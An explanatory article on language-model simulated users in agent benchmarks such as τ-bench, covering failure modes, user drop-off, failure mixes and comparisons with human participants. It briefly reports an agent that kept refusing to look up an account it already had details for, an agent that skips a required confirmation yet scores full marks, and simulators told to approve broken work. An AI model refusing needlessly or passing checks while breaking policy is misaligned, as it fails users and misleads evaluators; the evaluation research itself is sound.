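# Which AI failures simulated users reveal and which they miss

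## What a simulated user is and whom it stands in for

A simulated user is a program that plays the human side of a conversation so that developers can test the system on the other side. Today the program is usually a language model with a written role, such as a customer who wants to exchange a lamp. The system being tested, called the agent, talks with the user and may also use tools, such as a function that looks up an order or issues a refund. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists customer service, software engineering, clinical diagnosis and social interaction among the fields that now use simulated users in tests.

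Developers need simulated users because a user's second message depends on the agent's first reply, so a stored transcript stops being useful as soon as the agent writes something new. People can supply the replies, but slowly. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) expected participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four retail tasks from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for customer-service agents. At that pace, people would need about 140 hours to run all 115 of the benchmark's retail tasks eight times. Yao and colleagues paid $0.38 per retail task for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated user, so the same 920 conversations would cost roughly $560, and a computer can run many of them at once.

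Repeatability matters as well as price. A person who has exchanged the lamp once knows what the agent will ask the second time. A simulated user starts afresh from the same instruction and database on each run, with only its wording varying, so a tester can measure how often an agent succeeds at the same task.

### From agendas to language models

Simulated users are much older than language models. *Statistical User Simulation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* reports that researchers first proposed them to assess spoken dialogue systems before public release, and from the late 1990s also used them to optimise how such systems manage a dialogue. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) describes the hope behind this second use, which was that a system could learn a good dialogue strategy by trial and error. Learning this way takes far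 more conversations than volunteers are willing to have.

Some early simulators were statistical and estimated a user's next move from recorded dialogues. *A Comparison between Dialog Corpora Acquired with Real and Simulated Users* (Griol, Callejas and López-Cózar, 2009) tried out one that chose each answer based on the user's earlier turns, the system's last turn and the objective of the dialogue. Other early simulators followed hand-written rules and an agenda. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018) describes a version that starts with a random goal and some constraints (such as a cheap restaurant in the north of town), keeps the user's agenda in a stack, and updates the stack after every turn.

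An agenda is easy to inspect, but its rules take a lot of work to write and transfer poorly to new domains, as *MUSE* (2026) points out. Learning a simulator from data avoids that work, but it requires enough data and the result is harder to interpret, as *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) explains. With a language model, a paragraph of plain English is enough to define a user.

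Simulated users have usually started from a goal, something the user is trying to get from the dialogue. An agenda simulator draws its goal at random, Griol and colleagues' simulator conditions each answer on a goal, and a language model is given one in its prompt. A few neural simulators could change their goal partway through a dialogue.

### One τ-bench conversation

Yao and colleagues print several conversations in full. One, about a desk lamp, shows the whole procedure, with GPT-4o as the agent and GPT-4 playing the customer.

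The two models start with different information. The simulated customer's prompt gives it a user name and a postcode, and tells it to exchange a water bottle for a bigger one and a desk lamp for a less bright one, preferably powered by a mains adapter, then by battery, then by USB. If the agent asks for confirmation, the customer should exchange only the lamp. The agent does not see this prompt. It receives the shop's policy, which requires it to verify the customer's identity, list the details of any change and get an explicit yes before making it, and exchange items from a delivered order only once. It also has fifteen tools, seven of which can change the shop's database. The customer does not see the tool calls or their results.

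The customer opens by asking to exchange both items and mentions neither size nor brightness. When the agent asks for an email address, the customer makes one up from its user name. The lookup fails with that address but works with a name and postcode. The customer does not remember the order number when asked, so the agent finds the order through the customer's profile. The customer states its preferences only when the agent asks what the new items should be like. This gradual disclosure is deliberate. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the language model of that name, prints retail rules for the benchmark's successor that require the simulated user to write one line at a time and to give only the information needed for the current step.

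The agent reads the catalogue and offers two lamps with mains adapters, a black one with medium brightness for $135.24 and a silver one with low brightness for $143.02. The customer's current lamp has medium brightness, so only the silver one meets the request, but the customer picks the black one. It puts off the water bottle, as the last clause of its prompt requires, and accepts the agent's warning that a second exchange will not be possible. The agent lists the details, showing "Medium" for both the old lamp and the new one, and the customer says yes. A tool call writes the exchange to the database. The customer then sends the stop token, which ends the episode.

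A scoring program takes over from there. Each task carries a hidden annotation of the correct changes to the database, and the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the correct changes would produce. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information that the task calls for. In another retail task, for example, the customer wants to know two possible savings, and the program searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64". The annotation for the lamp task names the silver lamp and the database records the black one, so the agent scores 0, even though the customer approved the exchange. Errors in the other direction are possible too. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent which issues a return without asking for confirmation breaks the policy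 and may still score 1.

The same score also measures consistency when each task is run several times. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials at a task, the estimated chance that $k$ trials would all succeed is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Yao and colleagues average this estimate over tasks and call the result pass^k. An agent that succeeds in six of eight trials at a task scores 0.75 for $k=1$ but only 0.21 for $k=4$. GPT-4o, the best agent in the original experiments, solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single trial, but its pass^8 score was below 25%.

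### Why this user does not leave

Scoring by the final database only works if the simulated user has a definite goal and stays in the conversation long enough to reach it. If the customer might be happy with either of two lamps, no single final database would be correct. So Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the transcript and revised the wording until they were certain no ambiguity remained. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked every one with a low success rate.

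The lamp instruction gives the simulated customer no reason to give up. The customer has no deadline, no other shop to try, and nothing to lose if the conversation runs long. Some instructions add a mood (one customer is "in debt and sad today, but very brief"), but this changes the tone of the messages, not the goal. A conversation that goes badly can continue until the agent reaches its limit of 30 actions, counting both tool calls and messages.

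The score doesn't record whether the customer walked out. If the customer did, the database would be unchanged, and in most tasks the scoring program would give a 0, the same score as for the wrong lamp. But some retail tasks require no change to the database, so an agent whose customer left after the first reply could get full marks, unless the task also required some piece of information.

More recent prompts explicitly require the simulated user to stay. The guidelines in *InfoPO* (2026) forbid the user to end the conversation until the agent has completed all tasks, and the travel-booking prompts in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) allow the stop token only once all tasks have succeeded. *GLM-5* describes changing the user's prompt to avoid failures from "premature user termination". This change is sensible for testing whether an agent can finish a job,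 since a simulator that stops by mistake spoils the measurement. But it also treats an early exit as a fault in the simulator, whereas a real customer's early exit would be evidence about the service. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, gives the simulated user tools in a telephone-support setting and lists more predictable user behaviour as an advantage.

*UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing conversational recommender systems, includes a simulator that runs a separate "stopping prompt" before each message to decide whether to continue the conversation. This does not yet give the simulated user a realistic reason to stop.

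### Real users, recruited participants and simulated users

To test how well simulated users match people, researchers put people in the simulator's place. These people are often recruited participants doing a task that a researcher assigned, usually for pay, whereas a real user has their own purpose, bears the consequences and can leave at will. Studies tend to call both groups "real users", but the difference matters a good deal for any question about users leaving.

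Zhou and colleagues describe their 451 participants as real users. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a marketplace for paid study participants, and asked them to role-play the customers in the τ-bench instructions. Each participant typed a stop command once they believed the task was finished. A language model then graded the conversations, partly on whether the participant had followed the instructions "with reasonable effort", and the researchers kept only the conversations that passed. Seshadri and colleagues, who recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also call their participants real users. Their general instructions included the sentence "You want to complete all the requests mentioned in the instructions."

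So the participants received their goal the same way the language model did. Suppose an agent asks for the same identification three times, and 20 in 100 real customers would leave over it. Perhaps two in 100 participants would leave, because their job is to finish, and an effort check might then discard those two. The simulated user never leaves. Comparing the remaining participants with simulated users would show no gap in how often they leave, although the gap between simulated users and real customers is 20 points. The comparison would also miss changes in motivation. A customer can decide halfway through that the old lamp is good enough, but a participant told to exchange it has no reason to.

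Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing a customer differs from pursuing a genuine need. Participants on a fixed fee may hurry towards the end for reasons that no customer has, so the error may not always run in one direction. But the instructions in both studies encourage participants to finish, as does the effort check in one of them. A small difference between participants and simulated users in how readily they leave would therefore be weak evidence that simulated users have realistic patience. The studies give better evidence about phrasing, because the participants typed their own words. *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) directly compared recruited and real callers on a working bus-information line.

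### Failure modes, failure rate and failure mix

A failure mode is a kind of failure. The black lamp failure was a wrong tool argument, because the agent called the right function with the wrong item. Other modes include an omitted request, a needless escalation to a human colleague and a user who leaves because of a delay. The failure rate is the share of conversations that fail, or $F/N$ for $F$ failures in $N$ conversations. The failure mix is each mode's share of all failures, or $F_m/F$ for a mode $m$ with $F_m$ failures.

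Two tests can produce the same failure rate but a different mix of failure types. In the following invented example, the same agent holds 100 conversations with simulated users and 100 with real users, and fails 30 times in each set.

| Failure mode | Simulated users: failures (share) | Real users: failures (share) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool argument | 18 (60%) | 6 (20%) |
| Omitted request | 9 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
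| Needless escalation | 3 (10%) | 3 (10%) |
| User lost to delay | 0 (0%) | 15 (50%) |
| **All failures** | **30 (100%)** | **30 (100%)** |

The simulated test can mislead developers about what to fix, even though the matching 30% failure rates make it look accurate. Suppose they use it to set priorities and eliminate wrong tool arguments, and every conversation that had failed that way now succeeds. The failure rate drops from 30% to 12% with simulated users, but only to 24% with real users. The largest problem for real users, a slow agent, remains because it never appeared in the simulated test.

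Not all published figures give a mix in this sense. Yao and colleagues put each failed conversation in one category, so their shares add up to 100%. Seshadri and colleagues recorded each type of error separately, as a percentage of all tasks, and one conversation can count under several types. Their percentages show how often each error occurs, but converting them to shares of the failures would require the individual conversations.

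## How a user's behaviour decides which failures a test can find

In the invented table of failures, 15 of the 100 real users left because of delays and none of the 100 simulated users did, although the agent was equally slow with both. A slow agent loses users only if they are willing to leave. More generally, a failure appears in a test's results only if the user stays long enough to reach it and does what triggers it, and someone or something records it.

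### Reach, trigger and record

Each of these conditions depends on the one before, so the chance of observing failure mode $m$ in a conversation is a product of conditional probabilities:

$$q_m = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{trigger} \mid \text{reach}) \times P(\text{record} \mid \text{reach and trigger})$$

In usability testing, researchers watch people use a product to find its flaws. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, observed that the test user has to experience a problem and the experimenter has to realise that this has happened. For conversations, it helps to split the first condition into reaching the problem and triggering it, because the user largely decides how long a conversation lasts.

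The desk lamp exchange met all three conditions. The customer was still there when the agent offered two lamps, the customer chose the wrong one, and the scoring program found the wrong lamp in the database. If the customer had left when the email lookup failed, it would not have been offered the lamps, and if it had picked the silver lamp, it would not have triggered the failure. The program would not have recorded a skipped confirmation step if the agent had made that mistake.

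Simulated and real users can differ on each condition, and the differences multiply, so they can also cancel out. If simulated users reach a failure twice as often as real users but then trigger it half as often, the test gives the right frequency by luck. A change to the agent that affects only one of these factors will make the simulated and real frequencies differ.

Criticism, for example, is a trigger for a chatbot that handles it badly. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave seven simulators the same tasks that real users had brought to chatbots in about 1,000 conversations. The simulated users gave much more positive feedback than the real ones. The researchers point out that this makes it hard to see how a chatbot responds to negative feedback, however long the conversation runs.

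The test's record can also depend on the user if the user's reactions serve as the score. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) rank agents that build things such as web apps and games by counting the times a user accepts the work or stops, and subtracting the times the user corrects or rejects it. A user who approves a broken app therefore gives the agent a point. The researchers instructed some simulated users to approve broken work, and these users scored higher than the unmodified ones when the results of three existing methods for judging simulators were combined.

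### How far users get

Suppose a real user continues after each turn with probability 0.85, whatever has happened so far, while a simulated user always continues. To reach turn $t$, the real user has to continue $t-1$ times:

$$P(\text{reach turn } t) = 0.85^{\,t-1}$$

About 17% of real users ($0.85^{11}$) reach turn 12, while every simulated user does. If real and simulated users who reach that turn are equally likely to trigger a failure there, and the tester is equally likely to record it, the failure will show up about six times as often per simulated conversation as per real one ($1/0.167 \approx 6$). For a failure at turn 3, the factor is only 1.4. So a developer who ranks failures by their simulated frequency will tend to rank late ones too high.

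The simulated results also leave out early departures. By turn 6, $1 - 0.85^5$, or about 56%, of real users have left, while the simulation records no loss. Some of those users left because they had what they came for. Why they left doesn't affect the calculation for turn 12, because a user who leaves at turn 4, satisfied or not, can't run into a failure at turn 12. But it makes a large difference to any count of users lost, and you can't tell from the length of a conversation why the user left.

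*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,000 customer conversations with 1,000 simulated ones across four versions of a chat agent that the bank Nubank uses for card deliveries in Brazil. At least six user turns occurred in 24.0% of the customer conversations and 55.0% of the simulated ones. For at least eight turns, the figures were 10.6% and 25.2%. Other things being equal, simulation would over-represent a failure at turn 6 by a factor of about 2.3 and one at turn 8 by about 2.4. Both are well short of six, partly because these simulated customers stop once they have met their objective or it looks unreachable.

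Testers could try to fix the problem by cutting simulated conversations short, but results from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues suggest that this mostly makes the conversations look more realistic. Their simulated users took more turns than real ones, so when the researchers deliberately ended conversations too early, the lengths and mix of user actions came closer to the real data and some realism scores rose. However, the conversations ended at a fixed point, whether or not the agent had given the user a reason to leave.

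Fixed limits on conversation length also prevent a test from finding some failures. Liu and colleagues did not let their simulated users end a conversation before turn 4, and they stopped every conversation after turn 10. Their test therefore could not detect an agent losing a user at turn 2 or making a mistake at turn 12.

### When the leaving rate is not constant

The figure of 0.85 assumes that the leaving rate is the same for every user and at every turn. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that began with estimates of how long patients live after a diagnosis, drops this assumption. *Survival analysis for user disengagement prediction* (2022) applies it to people who stop using question-and-answer websites. Its central quantity is the hazard, the rate at which an event happens among those to whom it has not yet happened. If $h_k$ is the probability that a user who has reached turn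 $k$ leaves after it, then

$$P(\text{reach turn } t) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_{t-1})$$

Annoyance is one reason the hazard rises. *HERALD* (2021), which presents a method for detecting when people lose interest in a social chatbot, treats complaints as a clear sign of disengagement. It notes that complaints about repetition, being ignored or being misunderstood usually follow an error of that kind by the bot.

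Suppose the agent asks for the same identification again at turn 6, and from then on a real user continues with probability 0.60 instead of 0.85. The share of real users who reach turn 12 is then $0.85^5 \times 0.60^6$, or about 2%, so the simulated test over-represents the late failure by a factor of 48 instead of six. If the developer removes the repeated question, that share goes back up to 17%, and the late failure becomes eight times as common in production. Its frequency in the simulated test stays the same, because every simulated user already reached turn 12. The developer might well conclude that the repair had caused a new problem.

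Differences between users have the opposite effect. Suppose half of all users continue with probability 0.95 and the other half with 0.75, so the average still starts at 0.85. Then about 31% of users reach turn 12, and about 93% of those come from the 0.95 half. The over-representation falls from a factor of six to a little over three. The loss by turn 6 hardly changes, going from 56% to 49%.

Records of real conversations show both patterns. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports a mean of 7.5 exchanges and a median of 3 for ChatGPT conversations in the ShareChat collection. If users left at a constant rate, that mean would give a median of 5. ShareChat therefore has more short conversations and more very long ones than a constant rate would produce, as expected from a mixture of impatient and patient users. In another collection, WildChat, the mean is 3.3 and the median 2, which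 fits a constant rate. Nubank's customers became more likely to stop as the conversation went on. The published shares imply that about a fifth of those remaining left at each early turn and about a third at each turn between turns 6 and 8, though many of them may have finished their business.

Some simulators can leave a conversation, and a few have an explicit patience setting, but someone has to choose how likely they are to leave at each turn. The simulator in *UXBench Pro* (2026) tended to stop early with assistants that routinely offered to continue, though this may partly reflect its own stopping policy.

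### What more runs can and cannot find

Simulated conversations are cheap, so a natural response to a rare failure is to run more of them. If each run reveals the failure with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Let $p$ be the probability that a single run finds the failure, which is the product $q_m$ from above. If $p = 0.001$, a thousand runs find the failure with probability about 63%, and about 3,000 runs raise this to 95%. But $p$ is zero whenever any one of the three conditions has probability zero, and then no number of runs will find the failure. For example, if a simulated user never leaves, $p$ is zero for every failure that consists of losing the user, and extra runs only make the absence of those failures look more certain. Reweighting simulated results could shrink a count that is six times too high,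 but it can't correct a count of zero.

The formula comes from usability testing, where testers wanted to know how many people to recruit. Nielsen and Landauer fitted it to 11 studies (five user tests and six inspections by evaluators). They wrote the number of problems found by $i$ people as $N(1-(1-\lambda)^i)$, where $N$ is the total number of problems in the interface and $\lambda$ is the chance that one person finds an average problem. The mean $\lambda$ was 0.31, which implies that five people find about 84% of the problems, and many practitioners came to treat five users as enough.

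The fitted $\lambda$ varied widely around the mean. It was 0.12 for an office suite and 0.58 for one of the inspections, so five people would find 47% of the problems in the first case and 99% in the second. Nielsen and Landauer list reasons for such differences, including whether the test users are representative of the system's actual users.

Later critics objected that a single $p$ is wrong even within one study. Schmettow (2008), in *Heterogeneity in the usability evaluation process*, tested several published data sets and found that detection probabilities varied in most of them, which biases the formula's predictions. If half of an interface's problems have a detection probability of 0.60 and the other half 0.02, the average is 0.31, so the formula still predicts that five users will find 84% of the problems. They would actually find about 54%, nearly all of them from the easy half,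 and additional users would find the rest very slowly.

The choice of users also affects which problems a test finds. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) tested 60 users and drew random groups of five from them. Some groups found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. When the groups had 20 users, every group found at least 95%. Syntagm (2001), in the *SIGCHI Bulletin*, discussed a study by Jared Spool's team in which 18 users found less than half of a website's predicted problems. The article considers the tasks as a possible explanation, since usability tests had traditionally given people well-defined ones. Simulated users get instructions that are about as well defined as a task can be, which probably narrows the range of problems they run into.

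Variation between users also affects tests with simulated users, because testers often repeat the same few instructions many times. Suppose one user in a hundred triggers a certain failure with probability 0.1 in each conversation, and nobody else triggers it. The average $p$ is 0.001. A thousand conversations with a thousand independently chosen users would find the failure with probability 63%, as before. But a thousand conversations made up of 20 instructions, each run 50 times, would find it with probability of about 18%, because most sets of 20 include no user who triggers the failure. The repeats measure consistency but add very little to the variety of users.

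### The distance between two failure mixes

Reach, trigger and record together determine how many failures of each mode a test produces, and so determine the failure mix. To say how far a simulated mix is from a real one, researchers can use the total variation distance. For two mixes with shares $s_m$ and $r_m$ it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{TV}(s,r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m |s_m - r_m|$$

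It runs from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no failure mode in common. It is the smallest fraction of the failures in one mix that would have to change category to produce the other.

The following invented example uses the constant leaving rate from above, with 1,000 conversations of each kind and at most one failure per conversation. Each of the two agent errors affects 10% of the users who reach the point where it can occur. Of the 556 real users who have left by turn 6, 98 left without getting what they came for.

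| Failure mode | Simulated users | Real users | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool argument at turn 2 | 100 (50%) | 85 (42.5%) | 7.5 points |
| Omitted request at turn 12 | 100 (50%) | 17 (8.5%) | 41.5 points |
| User lost by turn 6 | 0 (0%) | 98 (49%) | 49 points |
| All failures | 200 (100%) | 200 (100%) | 98 points |

The failure rate is 20% in both columns, but the total variation distance is 0.49, which is half of 98 percentage points. About half of the simulated failures would have to change category to match the real mix.

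*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reports this distance on τ²-Bench tasks, counting only failures attributed to the agent and not those caused by the user or the environment. Simulated users without an added persona were between 0.24 and 0.36 from people, depending on the language model that played the user, and the smallest distance for any method was 0.18. One method came within five percentage points of the human success rate, but its failure mix was still 0.27 away. So a similar rate with a different mix, as in the invented tables, does occur in practice.

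Liu and colleagues applied the same measure to behaviour, comparing the kinds of feedback that simulated and real users give. The distance from real users was about 0.45 for GPT-4o-mini playing "a human user" and 0.07 for UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compare the shares of simulated and real users' actions that fall in each category, and add up the smaller share from each. The total equals one minus the total variation distance.

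The distance depends on how finely the tester sorts the failures. If a tester merged the last two modes in the example into "customer did not get everything they asked for", the distance would drop from 0.49 to 0.075 and the result would no longer show the lost users. Small samples tend to raise the distance. Two sets of 30 failures drawn from the same even three-way mix will differ by about 0.15 on average, just by chance. The formula also requires shares that add up to 100%, so it can't be used on the overlapping error percentages from Seshadri and colleagues.

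## Failure types with simulated and human users on the same tasks

Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with people on the same tasks, with the same agent and scoring program, so any difference between the two sets of conversations must come from the users or from chance.

GPT-4o was the agent in every conversation. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran each τ-bench retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three tasks from each level. Each participant got two tasks from the three harder levels and two from the three easier ones. The participants came from four countries and were grouped by country, dialect and age. Eight groups had about 40 people each and a ninth had 22, for a total of about 340 people and a little under 1,400 conversations.

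The simulated and human users worked from the same instructions, which left out the names and hints about temperament in the originals. In one task, the customer must exchange a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one, ask for the price of every option, and choose the most expensive. The customer also wants to exchange a garden hose for the type in another order.

Conversations with human participants averaged 14.3 to 16.3 turns, depending on the group, and those with simulated users averaged 16.2. Because these lengths are similar, the comparison mainly concerns what users do during a conversation rather than how long they stay.

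### Four types of error

Seshadri and colleagues checked each conversation for four types of error. An argument error is a wrong tool argument, as in the lamp exchange. A missing action is a required action the agent never takes, and an extra action is one the task does not call for. An output error means the agent left out or misstated information the task requires.

| Error | Simulated users | US, Standard American English | US, African American Vernacular English | Range across the nine groups |
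|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument error | 32.2% | 25.2% | 39.0% | 23.2–45.8% |
| Missing action | 17.8% | 18.5% | 23.0% | 15.8–25.3% |
| Extra action | 5.6% | 9.5% | 10.7% | 7.6–13.3% |
| Output error | 31.4% | 16.2% | 15.5% | 12.2–23.6% |

The frequency of argument errors and missing actions with simulated users falls within the range for the nine human groups. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that the agent completes its actions more reliably with simulated users, but it missed fewer actions with two of the human groups, the youngest speakers of Standard American English and the Kenyans. Extra actions were rarer with simulated users than with any human group, and output errors were more common.

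These last two results are based on few conversations. If the simulated figures come from the five runs that set the difficulty levels, there were 90 conversations, so 5.6% is five of them. Two more would have put the figure inside the human range. The 31.4% for output errors isn't a whole number of conversations out of 90, so it probably covers only the tasks that require some piece of information, which would mean even fewer conversations.

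If the result for output errors holds up, it would change what a developer fixes first. Output errors were nearly as common as argument errors and much more common than missing actions with simulated users, but less common than missing actions with American participants.

### Who caused the failure

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with participants to decide who caused each failure. They blamed the agent for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with participants, and the user for 40.0% and 62.2% respectively. They attribute the difference to people bringing ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance, while simulated users seem to follow instructions more precisely or adapt more readily to the agent. A developer who relied on simulated tests would then focus too much on the agent's execution and too little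 on its trouble with real users.

The agent alone was at fault in 22 failures with simulated users and 11 with human users. The samples are small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 44 percentage points. The researchers blamed both the agent and the user for one failure with simulated users and five with human users, so the agent contributed to 23 and 16 failures respectively, a narrower gap. They attributed the other five failures to neither side. Some of these may be faults in the benchmark, since Zhou and colleagues note that later audits found problems in the tasks and scoring of this version of τ-bench.

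The samples may also leave out human failures on tasks that simulated users always completed. The researchers matched the two sets on task difficulty. The five runs that set the difficulty levels necessarily produced 45 failures: 15 at the hardest level, then 12, 9, 6 and 3, and none at the easiest. If these are the 45 simulated failures that the researchers read, the matched human set contains no failures from the three tasks at the easiest level, although the agent sometimes failed on those tasks with people.

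The researchers made the judgements themselves, and it would have been hard to do so without knowing which users were simulated. Simulated users wrote "please", "thank you" or something similar in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for human participants, so a reader could often guess which kind of user had written a conversation.

Kantharuban and Mueller used a newer agent, GPT-5.2, and had a language model assign the blame for failures. It blamed the user for 21% of failures with people and for 9% to 35% of failures with plain simulated users, depending on which model simulated the user. The figure for people was 62% in the earlier study, but the agent, tasks, participants and labelling all differed, so it is hard to say which of them lowered it. Evidently, though, people are not always at fault more often than simulated users.

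### When a user's error is also the agent's

One kind of "user error" presumably comes from participants who misread or forgot part of their instructions. In one task, the customer has $1,131 left on a card and an order that costs more than $1,160. The customer first wants to split the payment. The fallbacks, in order, are to cancel the most expensive item, switch every item to its cheapest version, or cancel the whole order. A participant can easily forget the option to switch items. Real customers have no script to forget, so these errors come from the study, and a shop can learn very little from them.

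Other user errors are ordinary, such as a vague answer, a mistyped order number or a "yes" to a summary the customer hasn't read closely. Shops serve customers who make these errors every day, so an agent that can't serve them is failing at part of its job.

Kantharuban and Mueller give an example in which either the agent or the customer could be blamed. A customer gave a postcode, a first name and a user name that contained the surname, but never typed the surname separately. The agent kept asking for it and refused to look up the account. They count this as the agent's failure because the agent already had everything it needed. A stricter annotator could blame the customer for not answering the question.

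Users can't reliably tell whether a failure is the agent's fault or their own. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) studied people working with Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. Operator often froze without an error message, and some participants blamed the lack of progress on their own mistakes. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) describes a study in which users most liked it when they and the agent shared the effort of clearing up a misunderstanding, and least liked having to adapt to the agent on their own.

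A more useful test would be whether a competent human clerk, with the same messages and database, would have prevented the failure. In the lamp exchange, a clerk who knew that the customer wanted a dimmer lamp would have questioned the choice of one that was just as bright, so by this test the agent is partly at fault. Nobody has sorted the failures from Seshadri and colleagues this way. The share of failures with human users that a better agent could have prevented could be anywhere from 24%, if a clerk would have prevented none of the failures involving user errors, to 98%, if a clerk would have prevented all of them.

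### Calibration error by difficulty

Seshadri and colleagues also compared success rates at each level of difficulty. They adapted the expected calibration error, which normally measures whether a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|$$

Here $s_i^{\text{human}}$ and $s_i^{\text{sim}}$ are the agent's success rates at level $i$ with participants and with simulated users, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. A value of zero means the two rates agree at every level.

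For American participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points, even though the average success rates were similar (45.2% with participants and 50% with simulated users). Differences in opposite directions cancelled out in the averages. On the hardest tasks, where simulated users never succeeded, participants succeeded 30.8% of the time. On tasks where simulated users succeeded 60% of the time, participants succeeded 39.0% of the time. The researchers conclude that simulated users underestimate the agent on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones.

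Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because the simulated success rates in the formula were also used to sort the tasks into levels. A task that fails five times in a row isn't necessarily impossible, since a task with a true success rate of 30% does so about one time in six. On repeated attempts, results for the tasks at the extremes will tend to move back towards the middle, an effect called regression to the mean.

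For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Tasks with $k$ successes in five runs then have an average true rate of $(k+1)/7$, which is 14% at the hardest level and 86% at the easiest. Even if participants behaved exactly like the simulated users, the expected calibration error would be at least 8.6 points. This minimum would be lower if most tasks were either very easy or very hard. For example, it is 5 points under the arcsine distribution, a standard U-shaped distribution. So between a third and a little over half of the reported 15.1 points could come from the way the researchers formed the levels.

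If the rates are evenly spread, the artefact accounts for about half of the gap on the hardest tasks (14 of 30.8 points), but only about three of the 21 points at the 60% level. Each level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task can change a level's result substantially. Another five simulated runs, made after the levels were fixed, would have removed the artefact.

The same reasoning applies to an experiment with politeness. The researchers told the simulated users to use polite phrases sparingly and ran the 18 tasks again. Overall success fell only from 50.0% to 46.7%, but 11 tasks moved to a different level, which the researchers took as evidence that difficulty depends on the prompt. However, if success rates are evenly spread, about 11 of the 18 tasks should move even with the same prompt, so the result is not evidence that politeness matters.

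### Dialect, age and the model that plays the user

The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and in 39.4% of those with speakers of African American Vernacular English. After adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English. The gap in success rates grew with age, from 8 percentage points among people aged 18 to 34 to 12 among those aged 35 to 54 and 19 among those aged 55 and over. The last figure is the least certain because the oldest group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria, all aged 18 to 34, had success rates between 43.5% and 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

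The study can't separate dialect from race, because the researchers kept only White participants who described their everyday English as mostly Standard American and Black participants who described theirs as mostly African American Vernacular. So it's unclear whether dialect features in the typed messages confused the agent. The gap in service is a concern whatever its cause. A test with a single default simulated user can't detect the gap, because it has only one group of users.

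The calibration error also differed, at 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. This mostly repeats the finding about success rates, because if all levels have equal weight, the calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between the simulated and human average success rates. With a simulated average of 50%, the minimum is 0.6 points for the first group and 10.6 for the second.

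Giving the simulated user a first name and a home city from the participants' country reduced the calibration error by 7.9 points for India, left it almost unchanged for Nigeria and increased it by 8.6 points for Kenya.

The agent's success rate also depends on which language model plays the user. On all 115 retail tasks, with GPT-4o still the agent, the average success rate over three runs was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The standard deviations between runs were 1.2 to 3.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole nine-point spread. The researchers could not tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was better at playing a customer or had seen the benchmark during training.

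In Kantharuban and Mueller's experiments, the agent succeeded 61% of the time with people, 70% with one plain simulated user and 40% with each of two others. Depending on which model played the user, a developer would have overestimated the agent's success rate by nine percentage points or underestimated it by 21.

### Failures that simulated users cause

In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, simulated users caused 18 of the 45 failures in simulated conversations. A simulated user may invent a detail, ignore one of its instructions or end the conversation too soon. The scoring program detects only that the task failed, so it counts the failure against the agent.

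*τ²-Bench* includes an audit of errors by simulated users. Two annotators read each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the user, and compared every user message with the user's instructions. They counted an error as critical if it prevented the agent from completing the task, and as benign otherwise. In retail, 12% of conversations had critical errors and another 28% had benign ones.

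In one critical error, a retail customer confirmed a change to an order and sent the stop token in the same message, so the agent never got a turn to make the change. Anyone who looked only at the database would conclude that the agent had forgotten to act. In an airline task, the instructions told the customer to ask for a human colleague if the outbound flight was no longer available. Instead, the customer agreed to a search for another flight and ended the conversation. Invented details, such as a wrong payment method, were mostly harmless because the agent could correct them.

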